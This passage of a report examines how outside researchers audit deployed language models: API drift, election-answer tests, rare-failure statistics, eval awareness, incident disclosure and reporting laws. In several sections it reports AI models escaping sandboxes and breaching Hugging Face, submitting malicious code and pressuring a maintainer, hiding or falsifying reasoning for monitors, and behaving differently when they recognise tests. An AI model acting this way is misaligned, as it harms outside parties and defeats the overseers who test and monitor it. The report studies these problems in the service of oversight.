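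*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method for endpoints that return the model's probability for each possible next word. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities. These vary between identical requests, so the researchers compare their averages over several requests before and after a given time.

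The method could detect changes as small as one additional training step. On 290 slightly altered models, it scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.67. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146.

Chauvin and colleagues used this method to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes over a combined 31 years of tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, returned the necessary probabilities, so the method does not work on most of them.

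Text alone can reveal larger changes. Fang and colleagues repeated their factual questions on the original endpoints, and all 16 models remained consistent for seven weeks. When the researchers retested 11 of them after 179 days, ten were still consistent, but GLM-5's disagreement with its original answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

Such drift can also lead to false accusations against resellers. An auditor who collected GLM-5's answers in March and used them to test a reseller in September might have flagged an honest reseller for serving the current version. The auditor should therefore query the official endpoint again at about the same time as testing the reseller.

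### What a positive result proves

A positive result is evidence that the replies differ, subject to the test's false-alarm rate, but it does not identify the cause. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not try to distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or different graphics chips, because any of these could affect a customer's software.

Detecting a difference does not show that the service has become worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Two endpoints could be far apart because they failed in different ways; for instance, one gave incorrect code while another produced nonsense.

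An auditor has to test quality directly to find out whether it has fallen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that accuracy differed by 2.3 percentage points between two serving programs, but that is only about six questions out of 256, and the paper rightly does not rank the programs on that basis. By the formula used earlier for refusals, detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% with 80% power would take about 1,100 independent questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

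Proving which model produced a reply usually requires the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues recommend hardware that runs the model in a protected area and can confirm to customers which software and weights it is using. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the server's text output by only about 3%, but replies took 16% longer to begin. Providers would have to adopt the technology, and customers would have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

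## Do outside tests show what users experience?

An outside test can measure a model's replies correctly and still give the wrong idea of the product. Many tests go through the API, while most people use an app or website that adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Researchers also ask different questions than users do, and few can run enough trials to rule out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

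### The dispute over voting questions

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

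NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) includes the companies' responses. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web.

Anthropic's objection has some basis. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), every conversation on the Claude.ai website includes instructions on political neutrality, and people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates see a banner pointing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source. A tester who scores only the text of a reply will miss the banner. So both sides could be right. Claude may have given the same wrong deadline on the website as through the API, but next to a link that would let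 a careful voter catch the mistake.

Neither feature would correct the deadline itself, though a web search might. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. If Claude searched as often in the nonprofit's test, skipped searches could explain at most about 8 percentage points of a 33% error rate. Missing searches could explain far more if part of the test ran without search.

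A small web check could miss a real difference between the API and the web. Suppose Claude's true error rate was 33% through the API and 25% on the web. With 50 answers from each, the 95% margin of error on that 8-point difference would be about 18 points either way, so the results could easily look "comparable". Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 500 answers from each.

Another election test does not resolve the dispute. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 12% of answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or wrong, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an accurate and complete answer 64% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5.

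Both tests put Claude well behind OpenAI's product, but both reached Claude at least partly through an API, so the same error could affect both. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may differ from what a voter would see in an app. Smaller gaps in their ranking may also be due to chance. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 89% to 84%, but with 150 English answers from each, the margin of error on that difference is nearly 8 points.

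### What an API test leaves out

An API customer writes the system prompt or leaves it empty, whereas the company writes the one for its own app. This difference alone can greatly change how a model responds. In the *RefusalBench* experiments on protein design, changing the system prompt moved one model's refusal rate by 87 percentage points.

Safety filters can also differ between tests and deployment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The exercise ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on general-release models such as Fable 5. The model's 21% rate is alarming, but it does not estimate how often Fable 5's customers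 would encounter such behaviour.

An app may also choose which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, while API customers picked a model by name. A researcher who tested only the reasoning model would have overestimated the quality of many everyday answers. Testing only the cheapest model to save money could lead to the opposite error.

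A chatbot's answers may also depend on what information it has about the user. De la Fuente and colleagues set each query's location to the state in question but used no account, memory or earlier conversation. Real users may have months of stored chats, and a chatbot that has stored someone's home county could give that person a more specific answer than a tester would get. It could also repeat a mistake from an earlier chat. Location can affect what users see besides the text, since Anthropic designed its TurboVote banner for the US midterms and planned a similar one for Brazil.

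Long conversations are probably the most serious omission for the self-harm cases described earlier. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. Even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable, more replies would mean more chances to fail. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being bad, a test that sends one message at a time would measure a 1% failure rate, but a conversation with 50 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one bad reply (1 − 0.99^50).

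Researchers can reduce these problems by repeating a random part of an API test by hand in the app. They should use ordinary accounts and record the date, the subscription plan, the country and whether the product searched the web. If the answers agree within a stated margin, the larger API sample becomes much more useful. Researchers have to check each product separately, because one company's API may resemble its app while another's does not.

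### Whose questions do researchers ask?

An error rate is an average over a set of prompts, and researchers rarely have a random sample of what people ask. The nonprofit took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. These reflect popular searches, but people may write longer messages to a chatbot and explain their situation. Popular searches also leave out rare, high-stakes questions, such as how someone with an old conviction can regain the right to vote.

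De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials to make their questions realistic. But they chose states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average.

The wording of a question can also change which sources a chatbot uses. The nonprofit included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten close races. Gardner reports that for these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. Because all the attacks targeted one party, the results can't show whether chatbots handle attacks on the other party differently.

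Tests run only in English can also miss problems that users encounter in Spanish. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave accurate and complete answers to 71% of ordinary questions in English but only 55% in Spanish. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Researchers who want more realistic prompts can turn to public collections of real conversations. Two of the best known contain about a million each, and both attracted unusual users:

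- Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. They suspect that many users worked in technology, since the chatbot was on Hugging Face, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make from a named account.
- Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a site where visitors could try and compare models. They note that many visitors were hobbyists and researchers, who may have been testing the models and not using them for anything.

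Both collections are also old by now. They contain few of the long tasks with tools that people now give to AI agents.

Company reports draw on much better samples, but outsiders can't read the conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. They left out users who gave their age as under 18, banned users, and people who had opted out of sharing their data for training. These exclusions protect privacy, but they remove some of the people safety researchers would most want to know about, including the teenagers in the self-harm cases.

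Estimates of ordinary use differ widely between sources. Programming made up about 7% of English opening prompts in *WildChat* and 4% of messages in the ChatGPT study. In Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), software and mathematical tasks made up 37% of Claude conversations. The categories are not identical, but most of the gap probably reflects who uses each product. A prompt set that is representative of Claude's users would therefore be a poor sample of what ChatGPT's users ask.

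AI companies could help by publishing more. Wan and colleagues found that usage data and the effects of use are among the topics developers disclose least about. Commercial panels provide some of the missing usage data. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on more than 150 million conversations and finds that 70–85% of people asking about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Evertune sells this kind of analysis, and people who let a company collect their chats may not be typical users.

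Even rough usage figures can improve an estimate. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of voting answers in the nonprofit's test, the six other than ChatGPT had an average error rate of about 14.5%. If ChatGPT gets 80% of real questions and the others share the rest equally, the average user's error rate is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 14.5% ≈ 11%

That is lower than the published 13.9%, because most people use a product that did better than average. The correction accounts only for which product people use. If real users ask harder questions than those Google's autocomplete suggests, the true error rate they experience could still be higher than 13.9%.

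### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a researcher runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives these limits:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
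|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10,000 |

A product with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would complete 3,000 test trials without a failure about 97% of the time. It would still fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses.

In one of Anthropic's election tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, 300 of them harmful requests and 300 legitimate. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.5%, or 1% for the harmful requests alone. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, so they are of little use for estimating how often a new kind of attack would succeed.

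As in the comparison of refusal rates, the trials must be independent, and the scoring must also be accurate. If a judge model detects only 80% of failures and no failures are found in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.125% (3 / (0.8 × 3,000)), not 0.1%.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. In 300,000 trials of a product that fails once in 100,000 uses, a researcher should expect three real failures. An automated judge that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would also flag about 300 good replies, so people would have to read every flagged reply to find the real failures.

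A researcher can sometimes run fewer trials by testing where failures are most likely. Suppose 1% of uses involve people in distress, and the product fails in one of every 1,000 of these uses and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but 3,000 clean trials with realistic messages from people in distress would be enough to rule out a higher rate. This method works only if the researcher knows how common such uses are and failures elsewhere are negligible. Outsiders often have to rely on a company's own report for how common the uses are, and assume that failures elsewhere are negligible.

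### When a model suspects a test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, an assumption that has become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

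The 96% figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, how often it changed its behaviour, or how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it suspected a test just as often with real customers, and responded in the same way, the suspicion would not make its behaviour in tests differ from its behaviour in use. The figure also comes from an evaluation of a pre-release version. An ordinary question about voting hours gives a model much less reason to be suspicious than that evaluation did.

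The figure does imply that good behaviour in an obviously artificial scenario is weaker evidence than it used to be. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison uses a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

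Models do not always look better when they recognize a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six models studied did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions. Models may therefore do badly because they misunderstand what the tester wants.

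In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's investigation of the hacking exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the setting is simulated. This advice is sound for judging whether a model is capable of such behaviour, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that bad behaviour can be more frequent in tests than in use.

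Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. If a newer model appears safer than an older one in tests, part of the improvement could therefore come from being better at recognising them.

Outside researchers can't easily measure the effect. Hsu and Arnesen work at OpenAI and could compare evaluations with real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of the models its own staff use, alongside fixed tests. Outside researchers have no real traffic to compare with their test results, and they often see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, or no reasoning at all. Even the full reasoning may become less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor,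 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Outside researchers have the advantage of being able to behave like customers. A question typed into the ordinary app from an ordinary account gives the model few clues that it is being tested, and the model normally has no access to the 500 other questions the same researcher has asked. Researchers can also run each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the results differ, test recognition is a likely reason, but matching results are ambiguous because the model may have recognised both versions as tests or neither.

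### Who is allowed to test?

Companies' rules often make the most realistic tests the hardest to run. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred customers from extracting ChatGPT's output automatically, which pushes large studies towards the API. Meta's chatbot had no comparable API, so de la Fuente and colleagues entered 400 prompts by hand and reset the chatbot's memory after each one. At three minutes per prompt, that takes 20 hours, and 300,000 prompts would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

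API testing is cheaper, but the cost depends on the task. At one cent per reply, 300,000 replies cost $3,000. At $5 per run, 300,000 hour-long agent runs would cost $1.5 million, not including the cost of checking the results.

Companies can also close a tester's account. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Marcus and Southen report that Midjourney banned Southen, a film artist who had been investigating whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films. A company has good reason to block people who try to extract harmful material, and its software may be unable to tell them from researchers. But a researcher who depends on the same account for other work may decide not to run such tests.

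*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal and a technical protection for people who test a company's AI systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. The company would promise not to sue them and not to suspend their accounts. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, it could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension. If the company itself decided who qualifies, it could favour friendly researchers.

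*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds a system for handling the flaws that testers find. It proposes a standard reporting form, company programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a way to send each report to every company that may have the same flaw. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

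US law has given these proposals only limited support. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover tests for bias or bad medical advice. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from platforms' control over access, not from the ban. These exemptions run in three-year cycles, so the next decision is due in 2027.

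Voluntary protection has gone further. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research, but it binds only the companies that adopt it. Researchers therefore still have to read each company's terms before testing. Protection may differ between the API and the app, and between tests for security flaws and tests for wrong answers about voting.

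## What do outsiders learn only when someone discloses it?

When a company, an assessor or a reporter discloses something, researchers can check how much of it outsiders could have known the day before. Several disclosures from 2026 suggest that outsiders could sometimes have noticed an event if it affected another organisation or produced a public result, but could rarely have known who was responsible, how large the problem was or how the company had responded.

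### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The dates come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Mills (2026) had reported the pause for Axios on 26 September, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company paused because an AI agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

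For up to six days, then, outsiders would have needed a leak to learn of the pause. API tests would not have detected it, because a pause in training does not change the models that customers already use. Incident databases would not have recorded it, because it had no victim. The pause might have delayed a later release, but outsiders could not have distinguished a delay for safety from any other delay.

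Even an announcement can leave basic facts unclear. When OpenAI revealed an earlier pause in August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause in the past tense, while Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reported that the company "is pausing" some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what it stopped and when. A company could therefore keep or break one of the pledges to pause discussed earlier without any visible sign.

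### Thousands of incidents, six reports

Mills also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public, in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and trying to bypass monitors.

Ten days earlier, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had explained how the company would voluntarily disclose such behaviour. It came with six reports covering the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes all six as new, so public trackers probably had none of them.

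The gap between six and tens of thousands does not show that OpenAI hid nearly everything, because the larger number covers more than one company and includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Outsiders could not have worked out how many times Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox during testing. Anthropic's system card reported attempts in 1.5% of certain test runs. Those runs came from tests that the model could not solve without escaping, so the rate should not be applied to every run. Mills's sources put the number of test runs at leading companies in the hundreds of thousands or more, but readers of the card had neither the total number of runs nor the mix of tests.

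Some incidents became public because they left traces elsewhere. In late September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed a series of them, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and the breach of an Australian government website. Companies cannot disclose what their monitoring misses, and outside testers found weaknesses in that monitoring during 2026.

### Who submitted the malicious code?

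AISI's July hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 also left traces. AISI said in October that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, so the maintainer could have seen much of the attack as it happened.

Outsiders who saw a suspicious submission from unfamiliar accounts could not tell that an AI model had written it, let alone that the model was taking part in a government test. The maintainers of an incident database would have had no reason to list it. Outsiders learned where the submission came from only through the disclosure, and could not have found this by searching the news.

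Part of the story may have come out before October. AISI had found 19 instances in which Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks, according to a headline that Constellation Research links to. The headline seems to date from early September at the latest. If those instances include the July exercise, the October reports mainly added detail and an explanation.

The breach of Hugging Face was easier to trace. Hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board and hacked the company to improve their results on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face. A technology company can investigate an intrusion and draw attention to its findings much more easily than a lone maintainer can.

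### Models the public cannot use

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

Attentive outsiders could already have worked out part of this, namely that the companies had stronger models than they sold. An Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, found with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and the models behind the Hugging Face breach were also unreleased.

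Outsiders could not have known how the models behaved in internal tests, which a mathematical proof does not reveal. Mills's sources said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in those tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for human monitors.

Two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate is real, but weaker evidence about the models, because colleagues may be repeating the same few test results and readers can't see which sources had first-hand knowledge. The companies' replies add a little. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and mentioned that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

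An unreleased model has no model card to read or endpoint to query, but it can still affect people outside the company, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### Estimating hidden computing power

Outsiders sometimes try to calculate what a company won't publish. Computing power is the usual target, because it is a rough guide to how ambitious a model is. Research groups such as Epoch AI publish estimates for models whose developers give no figure. There are two common methods:

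training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

The first needs the model's size and the amount of training data, which leading developers usually keep secret. The second can draw on photographs of data centres, chip purchases and remarks by executives. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and an analyst settles on these ranges:

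| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Days of training | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Total operations** | **2.3 × 10^25** | **6.2 × 10^25** | **1.6 × 10^26** |

The highest total is nearly seven times the lowest. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so if their errors are independent, a more realistic range is about 3.5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, which spans a factor of three.

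That is precise enough for some purposes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this model would exceed that threshold under any of the assumptions. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26, and the analyst could not be sure whether the model exceeded it. The analyst also could not tell which of two similar rivals had used more operations.

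The independence assumption can also fail. If the analyst takes both the number of chips and the length of training from one misleading interview, both will be wrong. The method also can't detect a failed run that the company discarded or training at an unnoticed second site.

Checking outside estimates of training compute requires the true figures, which few people have. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed internal data on training compute at Anthropic this autumn. But Anthropic lists compute as commercially sensitive, so an assessor who has seen the figures may not be free to say how accurate an outside estimate is.

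### What the law makes public

Until recently, hardly any law required companies to report harm from general-purpose AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the EU had adopted such requirements by July 2025. Three US states have since passed laws on the largest developers. Most of these rules let the public read a company's plans, while reports of what went wrong go to officials:

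| Law | What the public can read | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Summaries of training data | Reports of serious incidents, and technical documentation |

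Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

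In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without names. Readers will learn roughly how many critical incidents companies reported, but won't be able to match them to products. The law also requires large developers to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are not public either, though this requirement is the closest the law comes to covering the models in Mills's November report.

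The published frameworks also have limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. One section describes how the company intends to report incidents to outsiders, but readers can't learn from it whether there has recently been an incident to report. The EU's code also calls for technical documentation, which CIO Dive notes is for EU officials to review.

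If all these laws had been in force last summer, California might have received a report on the Hugging Face breach, provided it counted as "critical", but the public would still have depended on OpenAI or Hugging Face to describe it. The pause in September was a company decision, and the laws' incident rules do not obviously cover it. Leading US developers also take part in a voluntary federal review of their models, but Axios reported in August that the review's details had not been made public.

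Officials have a reason to keep reports confidential. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims require opposite designs. Staff will be less willing to report a near miss to an agency that may fine their employer. They suggest a separate system for each aim.

Aviation shows how much a well-designed reporting system can collect. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that reports to the US aviation regulator captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%. AI has no equivalent, even though knowledge of its failures is spread across developers, the businesses that use their models, and the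 people harmed. Some AI failures, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan, are also much harder to recognise than a bird strike.

### What companies tell their investors

US securities law is an exception to the general secrecy. It requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to publicly disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

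Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies warn in these filings of the harms that later occur. They collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one of the 9,001 incidents in their pooled databases. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, the main model's labels closely matched a human's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 and 0.89, respectively).

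Most incidents dropped out, because only 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC. Of these, 1,901 had suitable filings both before and after the event, and the researchers placed each in one of four groups:

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
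| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 show how matching incidents to company filings works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in the filing before the incident or the one after it.

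The headline figure of one half depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The undisclosed share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. The 24 types are a sensible compromise, but they favor the companies, because almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

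The difference between kinds of harm is more robust:

| Kind of harm | Disclosed, all years | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 67% | 39% (2016–19) | 81% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups | 40% | 15% (before 2024) | 97% (since 2024) |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 2% | 1% (before 2024) | 4% (since 2024) |
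| All matched incidents | 50% | 32% (2022) | 74% (first half of 2026) |

Companies that list more risks will match more incidents by luck, so Allmendinger and colleagues estimated the matches expected by chance by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%. The gap between system failures and social harms also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the risk type involved in 66% of its system failures and in none of its social harms.

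Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose a harm in their filings when it threatens their finances. A person can sue a company for violating their privacy, but nobody in particular can sue over a less reliable supply of news. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study examined disclosures and not costs, so it cannot show whether the missing harms cost the companies little or whether the companies failed to disclose expensive ones. Nor does a missing risk prove that a company breached disclosure rules, because an incident that is serious for its victims may be immaterial to a company of Alphabet's size.

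The filings are nearly useless for learning about particular events. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a company had already disclosed the relevant risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms. Tesla was a rare exception, naming its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash. The improvement since 2022 therefore shows that companies issue broader warnings, but it is little evidence of whether they admit what has happened.

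The sample leaves out some of the most important companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because they had no SEC filings to match. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The sample also underrepresents misuse by malicious people, which makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but 8% of those matched, partly because many such reports name no company. Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, so future studies should be able to include it.

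### Assessors inside the companies

In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The paper also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. In mid-November OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

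METR had already been working at Anthropic since August on a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The terms differ:

| | Anthropic, research speed | Anthropic, October terms | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Six METR researchers | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | About 15 interviews, and data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Whatever falls within each agreed scope |
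| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Publication | METR may say whether its findings depend on redacted material | No veto, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

The October categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). They are clearly better for readers than the terms of the earlier assessment, but their value will depend on how Anthropic applies them.

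The earlier assessment shows that this kind of access can give the public an estimate, but not a precise one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

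One input was a capability index based on benchmark scores. For Anthropic's models, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. An outsider could have found some acceleration from published scores, but estimating how much of it was due to AI would have been much harder. METR guesses about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

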